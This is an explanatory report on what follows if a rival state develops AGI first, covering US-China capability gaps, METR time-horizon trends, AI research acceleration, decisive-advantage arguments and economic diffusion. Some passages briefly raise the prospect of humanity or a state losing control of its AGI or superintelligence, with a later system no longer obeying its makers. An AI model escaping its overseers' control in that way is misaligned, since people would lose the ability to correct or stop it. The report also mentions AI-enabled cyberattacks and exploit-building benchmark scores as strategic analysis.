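# If a Rival State Develops AGI First: The Race, the Balance of Power and the Risks for Other Countries

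## The question, the terms and where countries stand

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most or all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Much AI policy, especially in Washington, is based on the assumption that one state will develop AGI before its rivals and gain greatly from it. The states considered are nearly always the United States and China, whose companies make the strongest AI models. This assumption influences which chips countries let their firms export, how cautious AI developers think they can be, and what militaries plan for.

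Suppose a government learns that its rival has AGI and it does not. Both states still have the armies, factories and nuclear weapons they had the day before. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not bring dominance by itself. The state that has it must still use it to gain wealth and influence without sacrificing too much, and some of those attempts could fail.

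Each government must now expect something different. The leader (the state that has AGI first) has to decide how quickly to use it, and for what, before the other side catches up. The follower has to guess how long catching up will take and what might happen to it in the meantime. Its information may be poor, since CNAS warns that AGI might arrive without any discrete moment that outsiders could observe. All other states, including the two states' allies, have to find out whether they can buy or borrow the technology, and on whose terms.

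The United States sees China as its rival in the race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects examples of the resulting rhetoric, including President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) advises American officials to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

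For China, the rival is the United States, and the scenario is much less hypothetical. American companies are ahead now, and American export controls prevent Chinese buyers from getting many of the best chips, so a rival with AGI would be a continuation of present trends. AGI is also only one of China's aims in AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing in areas other than frontier models, partly because of policy and partly because of the constraints they face.

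Countries such as Canada or Kenya have a different problem, because they will probably get AGI by buying access to it or by running a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) a developer has published. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes one such "open-weight" model from Beijing that companies and governments would be able to adapt and run on their own systems. These countries also face the hazards early. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in April 2026 that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away.

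### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ in how many tasks a system must perform and which humans it must match. Rendall and colleagues require it to perform most cognitive tasks at the level of the most competent humans. CNAS requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is a much easier standard to meet. People also disagree about whether a system must do whole jobs or only separate tasks, and whether it must keep learning as it works. These disagreements are about how to use the term, so measurement cannot settle them.

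Well-informed people can look at the same models and disagree about whether AGI exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared it "already here" in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, and Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors wrote in *Nature* in 2026 that the evidence for human-level intelligence in AI is clear. Their position is defensible if "general" means broad, since a single model now handles an enormous range of subjects. It is weaker if the standard is a competent colleague. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its own capability index. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but most definitions of AGI refer to this kind of work.

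Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above fieldmice. Much of what people fear from a rival's AGI is really a fear of superintelligence, which they assume would quickly follow. They usually assume this because they expect an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Rendall and colleagues think the AI coding agents that developers now rely on are arguably an early stage of this loop. The loop still needs people, however. A new Epoch test found that frontier models cannot yet automate AI research and development, as Stewart (2026) reports in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

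### What frontier AI takes, and who has it

Building frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, takes chips, electricity, researchers, algorithms, data and a great deal of money. The United States and China differ most in their access to chips. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate the American share of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Chinese companies can probably use more than China's share, because they also rent computing power and smuggle chips. Stewart describes trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. Neither superpower makes the best chips alone, since the leading factories are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea.

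China leads in electricity. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), counts nearly 2,000 gigawatts of new generating capacity there since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. China also has more researchers, though higher pay and better access to chips draw many of them to American labs. Algorithms spread easily between countries. Wang attributes Chinese labs' closeness to the frontier partly to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is harder to say who leads in data, because much of it comes from the public internet and developers increasingly produce more with the help of other AI systems, which requires chips. Stewart puts annualised AI revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and about $11 billion for six leading Chinese companies combined.

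Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, because computing power was the only thing it lacked. He has changed his mind. The gap in computing power is still widening, and he expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. If he is right, China's chip shortage will last beyond the dates most current forecasts give for AGI.

### The gap in late 2026

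The strongest public models are American. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues report that it scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on the 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which also tested Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

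The Chinese model that changed opinion was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. It immediately topped a ranking of models by how well they code the visible parts of websites. Axios reported shock in Silicon Valley, where people had been reassured by estimates that American models were six to twelve months ahead. In its *Kimi K3* announcement, Moonshot AI acknowledged that the model trailed the best American models of that month, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in overall performance. Moonshot's strong domestic competitors include Z.ai and DeepSeek, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts dozens of capable Chinese developers with three leading American ones.

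How many months does this come to? The published answers run from a couple of weeks to nine months:

- Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.
- In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a Chinese model released in June with GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which makes six months. In hacking skills the match was with a model four months older.
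- The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Kimi K3*, put that model at least four months behind, with six as his best guess.
- Wang's figure for November is six to nine months, without a stated method.
- Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* passes on the lowest estimate, a couple of weeks, in its account of a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute.

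Estimates of the gap differ partly because analysts measure it in different ways. The Epoch index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) on a single scale, because models tend to max out any one benchmark within one to three years. To turn a score into months, an analyst takes the Chinese model's score and looks up when an American model first reached it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous scaling01, points out that scores rise in jumps from one release to the next, so an exact match is rare. The analyst can count from the nearest American model above, which makes the gap look short, count from the nearest one below, which makes it look long, or fit a smooth line through all of them. Kimi K3 beat every American model except two very recent ones, and counting from the release of those two is a poor guide because it almost automatically gives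 a gap of weeks. The 2026 estimates with a visible method range from four to eight months.

A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. At the end of 2025 the best Chinese models scored about 145 on the Epoch index and the best American one about 154, a gap of roughly 9 points that the American frontier had taken some eight months to cover. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed models on average, or 8 points. The gap in points has therefore hardly changed, while the gap in months has roughly halved, because the frontier now moves faster. It rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by about 20 in the twelve months to November 2026. The comparison is rough, since the first gap is for Chinese models and the second for open-weight ones, and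 Epoch revised its scoring in between. Still, it supports Mowshowitz's remark that "the months are denser now", and it suggests that much of the talk of China closing in reflects American acceleration.

Percentages are worse still. Caixin Global (2026) took from Stanford University's AI Index a difference of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record. How large such a number comes out depends on how hard the test is. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three American models, in percent, make this plain:

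| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced high-school mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Repairing public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
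| Building attacks from known software flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

In school mathematics, every model scores near the maximum and China has caught up. But on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private so that no developer can train on it, the Chinese model scores about half as high as the best American one. Kimi K3's results were similarly uneven. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it ranked first in website coding but scored about 39 percent on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test, where some American models scored close to 90 percent.

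### What a gap in months leaves out

These figures measure the age of the American capabilities that China has just matched. A follower would care about lead time, which is how long it needs to reach the leader's current capability. The two are equal only if the follower keeps its pace. It could slow down if it loses access to chips or to the American models it distils from, or it could arrive early by stealing what it lacks.

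The comparisons also rest mainly on models that outsiders can test. They leave out any system that a company or government keeps to itself, and a state that had just built AGI would have reasons not to share it.

Capability indexes also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Stewart reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 and 170 million copies of a frontier model at once, as agents working without a break. If two states had equally good models but one had seven times the computing power, that state could run about seven times as many copies, yet a capability index would rate the two equal. Nor do the indexes measure whether a country's firms, laboratories and armed forces make any use of what its developers have built.

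### Three questions that people run together

Who will have AGI first, what being first is worth, and what other states should do about it are separate questions. Much of the public argument, including Trump's slogan, treats an answer to one as an answer to all three. Someone can be confident that the United States will be first and still agree with CNAS that it is uncertain whether capability will lead to power. Rendall and colleagues take the possible prize very seriously but oppose a race for it, because at most one side could win and haste makes it more likely that nobody controls the result.

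The figures for late 2026 are mostly evidence about which country will develop AGI first. They favour the United States, by a margin that Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Chan and Castillo (2026) in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, calls "narrow and fragile". They are much weaker evidence about how much that lead would matter. A six-month lead is trivial in most technologies, but it would be enormous if AGI brought decades of progress in that time. Whether it could let one state dominate all the others depends on how much that state could do before a rival caught up.

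## When a lead would be decisive

The first state to develop AGI could gain anything from a profitable year for its software companies to control of the world. Because people discussing the race often switch from one to the other without saying so, it helps to have separate names for gains of different sizes.

A first-mover advantage is any gain from being first, however small or brief. The United States arguably has one now, since its AI companies earn far more than China's, but this does not amount to domination.

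A decisive economic advantage, a term from the think tank RAND, is a self-reinforcing economic lead that grows until the follower can no longer restore the balance. A state might use AGI to design chips and run factories, spend the proceeds on more chips and factories, and pull further ahead every year. The follower would still be an independent country with an army, but it would become steadily poorer by comparison.

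A decisive strategic advantage is larger still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". A leading state would have this advantage if it could disable a rival's nuclear forces, close the rival's AI laboratories and stop anyone from opening new ones, all with losses it was willing to accept.

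### How the idea reached policy

Bostrom focused more on rival projects than on rival states. He argued that the chance of one project gaining a decisive lead depended on how long the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence took, compared with the gap between competitors. If it took days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before any other had started. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. If it took months or years, either outcome would be possible.

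Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this argument to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because AI might go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in that time. He expected the military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues collect the central passages in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

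These writers agreed about what the winner would gain, but Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race, while Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted states to deter one another from trying for a monopoly. Both proposals depend on a lead being decisive, which Bostrom had treated as one of several possible outcomes.

### The argument in five premises

Amadori and colleagues call the belief in such an outcome the "dominance doctrine". Once AI can do AI research, its supporters expect any gap between the leader and the rest to grow ever faster. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons, and eventually it can neutralise its opponents quickly and at little cost. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

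1. Progress after AGI is so fast that a lead of a few months is a very large gap in capability.
2. The leader keeps its lead for as long as it needs.
3. The leader can turn its capability into usable power within that time.
4. This power is enough to overcome all resistance, including that of states with nuclear weapons.
5. The leader is willing and able to use it to dominate the others.

The conclusion depends on all five premises being true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power), so a person can think each premise likely and the conclusion unlikely. The 80 percent is only an illustration, and someone who expects superintelligence within weeks of AGI will rate most of the premises higher.

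The next sections cover whether a lead would last and whether it could defeat a nuclear-armed state, because both questions need a longer discussion. A decisive lead would also depend on how fast AI progresses, whether the leader can turn its capability into power, and whether it is willing to use that power.

### What six months are worth

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, and that the best public models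 reach up to 27 hours. The doubling time has become shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

At that rate, a six-month lead is 6 ÷ 3.6 = 1.67 doublings, and 2 to the power of 1.67 is about 3.2. So if the leader's best model can do 27-hour tasks half the time, the follower's can do tasks of about eight and a half hours. That is more than three working days against one. The same sum for other leads and other speeds gives these ratios between the leader's time horizon and the follower's:

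| Time for horizons to double | Four-month lead | Six-month lead | Eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days (long-run rate) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 1.2 months (three times the November pace) | 10 | 32 | 102 |

The bottom row is hypothetical. At the present pace, the American lead equals one or two doublings. Progress would have to become about three times as fast for the lead to equal five or six.

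The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty about human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect the leader's and follower's horizons equally, so their ratio would still be 3.2. The ratio would be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

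### Why 3.2 times the task length is not 3.2 times the power

The length of a task is a rough guide to its difficulty, and difficulty has no fixed relation to usefulness. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same increase in temperature. A test can show which of two models is better without showing how many times better it is.

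The real difference in power could be larger or smaller than the 3.2-fold difference in time horizon. Suppose an expert needs twenty hours to break into a certain kind of military network. A model with a 27-hour horizon would often succeed and one with an 8.5-hour horizon would usually fail, so the leader would have a weapon the follower lacked. But if the most useful tasks took two hours, both states could do them and the gap would hardly matter.

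A model also fails half the time at tasks as long as its time horizon. That success rate is good enough for work that someone can check and repeat, such as searching for software flaws, but it is a poor basis for a surprise attack, which a state can try only once.

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and AI is weaker on tasks that do not. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its own data, with the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. Diplomacy, strategy and command are much more like the tasks on which models lag.

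Neither a time horizon nor a capability index measures how many copies of a model a state can run, or what ships, factories and officials it already has.

### Whether progress will speed up

The case for a decisive lead depends on progress becoming much faster once AI does most AI research. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on unusually deep access to the company. In the year to October 2026, the capabilities of Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

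In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much help the researchers must be getting. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and only the algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has sped up two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of each, so doubling or tripling it with the same computing power takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times the labour. She calls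 this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

OpenAI's figures also show acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text before the later stages of training. Since early 2026, this measure has improved about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. It is based on a single dataset made from OpenAI's own code. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the measure is independent of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write programs.

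OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured what happens when the company's researchers hand real work to AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, compared with 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had on the shorter ones. This suggests that the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, though it would have nearly quadrupled at METR's rate.

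OpenAI's agents also handle much shorter tasks than METR's tests found, succeeding about half the time on tasks of two to four hours rather than 27. They succeed 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. People still decide what to work on. Fortune (2026) reported in September that high-level planning was a minimal share of what OpenAI's researchers delegated.

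Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures refute the forecasts. He calculates that, at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the difference is growing. His critics object that some of the tasks were impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose data he uses. Neither objection removes the gap between test questions and office work, but a follower would be unwise to dismiss the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead.

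The general case against an intelligence explosion predates these data. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that in most fields each new advance takes more research than the last. He also argued that when one part of a process speeds up, the other parts still limit the whole, and that large improvements in the underlying technology may bring only modest gains in intelligence.

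In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) uses the METR assessment to reconsider three links in the feedback loop. First, better AI must supply more research labour, and he now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed. Second, the extra labour must produce more research even without more chips for experiments. Progress has already doubled in this way, so he rejects the strictest views about bottlenecks, though a shortage of chips could still slow progress later. Third, more research must produce better AI, and the new evidence changed his view of this link only slightly. He expects AI research to be fully automated soon, but thinks whether an explosion follows "could go either way".

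Even without an explosion, Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times faster. Measured from today's pace, the upper end of that range would produce the result in the bottom row of the table, so the premise about speed does not depend on the most extreme forecasts. The evidence for that premise is good in AI research but much thinner in the fields a government would care about most.

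### How large the gap would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in AI progress would let a state dominate everyone below it, including a rival only one step behind. People who favour racing often assume that there is such a threshold. If AI instead improves through a long series of levels, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Getting to AGI first would then be decisive only if the leader also got far ahead.

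The lead a state needs to dominate its rivals is the number of doublings in task length required, multiplied by the time each doubling takes. Suppose domination took a thousandfold advantage in task length, or about ten doublings. At 3.6 months each, the leader would have to be three years ahead. For a six-month lead to be enough, task length would have to double about every 18 days. No one knows how many doublings domination would take, and task length may be the wrong measure. But the example shows how a lead of months could matter without being decisive.

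Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give reasons why such a gap would be hard to open. Pushing the frontier forward may be harder than catching up with it, and a follower could steal the leader's models or sabotage or bomb its data centres. They admit that a gap could still open if each generation of AI found much better algorithms for the next, and they leave the question open. Their doubts are a strong objection to the idea that the race has a finishing line, but a weaker one to the idea that a leader could pull far ahead if its progress did explode, because it could then advance fifteen levels while its rival advanced one.

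### Turning capability into power

CNAS describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. AGI could raise economic growth and productive capacity, give a state more influence over the information people see worldwide, and provide new military capabilities. It could also cause a large-scale loss of control or have downstream political effects. The study calls its method "informed speculation", which is a fair description because no one has data on how a state would use AGI.

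Two of these mechanisms could easily make the leader weaker. A state that lost control of its AGI might be the first victim, and one that put millions of its citizens out of work could be too occupied with domestic problems to dominate other countries. CNAS therefore recommends programmes to cushion the effects on American society. Even the useful mechanisms work only if AGI can do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than other methods.

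Some of the weapons that could make a lead decisive would also take time to build. The forecasts that Amadori and colleagues collect include cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, systems that fill a battlefield with false information, drone swarms, and missile defences with thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. A leader might have the first two within weeks because they are mostly software, but the others need factories, materials and tests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics has been slow.

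Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months could be decisive in AI, but he expected older militaries to become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". If the weapons take that long, a lead of months would have to grow in the meantime to be decisive, so much of the argument depends on whether the leader can stay ahead.

Organisations may adapt more slowly than factories. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI will be transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. An army has to write new doctrine, retrain its officers and learn to trust an AI system before it can use it in combat. The usual reply, that AGI would do much of this work itself, seems right for a new cyber unit staffed mainly by AI but doubtful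 for a navy. A government that felt its survival was at stake would also change faster than a company, as governments have in past wars.

CNAS divides the future into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. If the follower catches up in six months, the leader has very little time in the third phase to build anything large, so a decisive lead is easier to imagine in hacking or persuasion than in conventional war, unless an intelligence explosion comes first. In that case, the leader might have superintelligence by the time the follower reaches AGI, and the fourth phase could still be very unequal.

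### Whether the leader would use it

A state with the power to dominate might decline to do so. Aschenbrenner imagined that a victorious United States would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules against the spread of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. Neither vision involves conquest, but Amadori and colleagues point out that such plans depend on one side getting ahead and then pressing the others to accept limits on their AI. Beijing might see little difference between that and domination.

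There is one weak historical precedent. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet nuclear programme. But it had few bombs at first and a war would have been devastating, whereas people who believe AGI would give a decisive advantage expect the leading state to win with few losses.

The leader must also be able to control its AGI in order to use it. The dominance doctrine assumes that it can, but many people who expect equally fast progress think humanity would lose control of superintelligence, in which case no state would win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even if the first AGI obeyed its makers, a later and more powerful system might not, or a small group might seize the technology for itself. A government would have to hold back some of its power to guard against these risks, and might soon lose that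 power if it ignored them.

The United States faces a more ordinary obstacle because private companies own the leading models. The government would first have to get access to them, and the companies, the courts or the voters might object. A state with fewer checks on its rulers could act sooner. A follower has less evidence about the leader's will to act than about the other four premises, so it cannot safely assume the leader will hold back, even if restraint is more likely.

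### Whether anyone would know

A leader would probably not risk a war without knowing that its advantage was decisive, and a follower without that knowledge could not bargain or prepare. CNAS acknowledges that its four phases might blur together, and recent events suggest that they would.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a much simpler threshold. The company reaches it when its overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. That same week, Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. "Most cognitive tasks" would be far harder to judge than this threshold, which included a number and applied to a company that had all the data.

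Outsiders see much less. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models can argue that there was a single jump in early 2026 and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Ryan Greenblatt, who follows these matters closely, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In late November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

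Companies have a good reason for secrecy because openness helps their competitors. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements for the sake of shared safety standards, but acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". A government that wanted to hide its AGI would not have to make the securities filings required of public companies.

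Spies might find out how far ahead the leader is, and so might an outside evaluator if the leader let one in. CNAS recommends that the United States track both the performance of frontier systems and the inputs to AGI. Chips and power stations are the easiest inputs to see, but they can mislead. According to Davidson, computing power did not grow faster during the recent speed-up. Only research labour did, and AI supplied most of it, so a rival watching Anthropic's data centres would have noticed nothing unusual in the year that the company's progress doubled.

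## Whether an economic lead would grow or fade

The first state to have AGI would probably grow richer from it, but people disagree about whether other states would catch up. Some expect the technology to spread abroad, as steam power, electricity and computers did, until the gap has more or less closed. Others expect the gap to widen every year, because a country can use AGI to make more AGI, and the leader can make the most. A follower could reasonably wait and copy the leader if the technology is going to spread, but waiting would be about the worst thing it could do if the gap is going to keep widening.

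### Why adoption has mattered more than invention

The historical case that a lead would fade comes from general-purpose technologies, which have so many uses that they change most of an economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared how the great powers handled these technologies. He concluded that the countries that gained most had spread a technology widely through their own economies, and often lacked the most impressive inventions.

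Late nineteenth-century Germany had leading chemists, but the United States became the more productive economy by using machine tools and basic chemical processes in many industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through American firms, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s. Ding explains these outcomes mainly by "skill infrastructure", meaning education and training that produce a broad base of engineers. Mechanics' institutes provided such training through night lectures during Britain's Industrial Revolution, as universities did through computer science degrees in the computer age.

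Ding's theory predicts that the country that adopts a technology best will pull ahead, whether or not it invented it, so a state that got AGI second could still overtake the first by using it better. Ding expects the United States to do well because AI skills are spread more widely through its economy than through China's, and he thinks Washington worries too much about inventions leaking to China. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (December 2025), he was still arguing that implementation matters more than innovation.

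The roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects four reviews of the book and Ding's reply. Daniel Drezner objects that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that productivity lags so far behind invention that a shift in power begins decades before it takes effect. David Kang thinks Japan failed for a simpler reason, that it had too few people. Ding answers that Japan's total output reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s, and that China's is now only around 65 percent.

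In the same roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers, so that its ability to copy itself drives its spread. Steam engines and computers needed engineers to install them and employees who knew how to use them, and training those people took a generation. AGI could supply the engineers itself. A follower short of skilled workers would then lose its main handicap once it had AGI, but the leader would also have months in which its economy could change faster than any in Ding's cases. Ding did not address this question in his reply.

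### How one country could outgrow the others

Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, takes the opposite view in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the essay speculative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. A country today cannot simply buy more workers with its output, but he argues that with AGI and capable robots it could. More output would then pay for more labour, which would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would keep rising.

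In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. Output at time t is then Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the speed. Suppose one economy is twice as large as another, and the larger initially grows at 10 percent a year and the smaller at 5 percent. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after five years, six times after eight years and eleven times after nine. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, it would have stayed twice as large. The formula gives infinite output in year ten, so it can only describe a period before land, energy or something else runs short.

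Davidson then raises objections to his own argument. Countries trade, so a large trading bloc can outgrow a large country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share after AGI, based on Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution, and that China could if superintelligence needs a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

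No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level for a time. Davidson thinks a country that expected to double its economy every year might accept that, or threaten to cut off trade to get favourable terms. He also considers whether a bloc would hesitate to outgrow its partners for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A single country with a strong government would not have this problem.

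Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, and the leader's own companies would help them, because AGI is most valuable in combination with factories and workers, most of which are abroad. He imagines American AI teaching German workers in German factories to build better robots, which would leave Germany with the robots. Washington could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this as a coalition, by extending today's chip controls against authoritarian countries.

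One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks this gives too much weight to copying. The commenter argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human employees are left to leak secrets or spy, and that even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a fair point about AI research secrets, but it applies much less to robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart.

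### A constant lag and a growing gap

A follower could copy the leader as fast as ever and still end up much poorer than it. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an essay from Coefficient Giving, compares this to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch. They stay the same number of seconds apart, but the distance between them grows because they are going faster.

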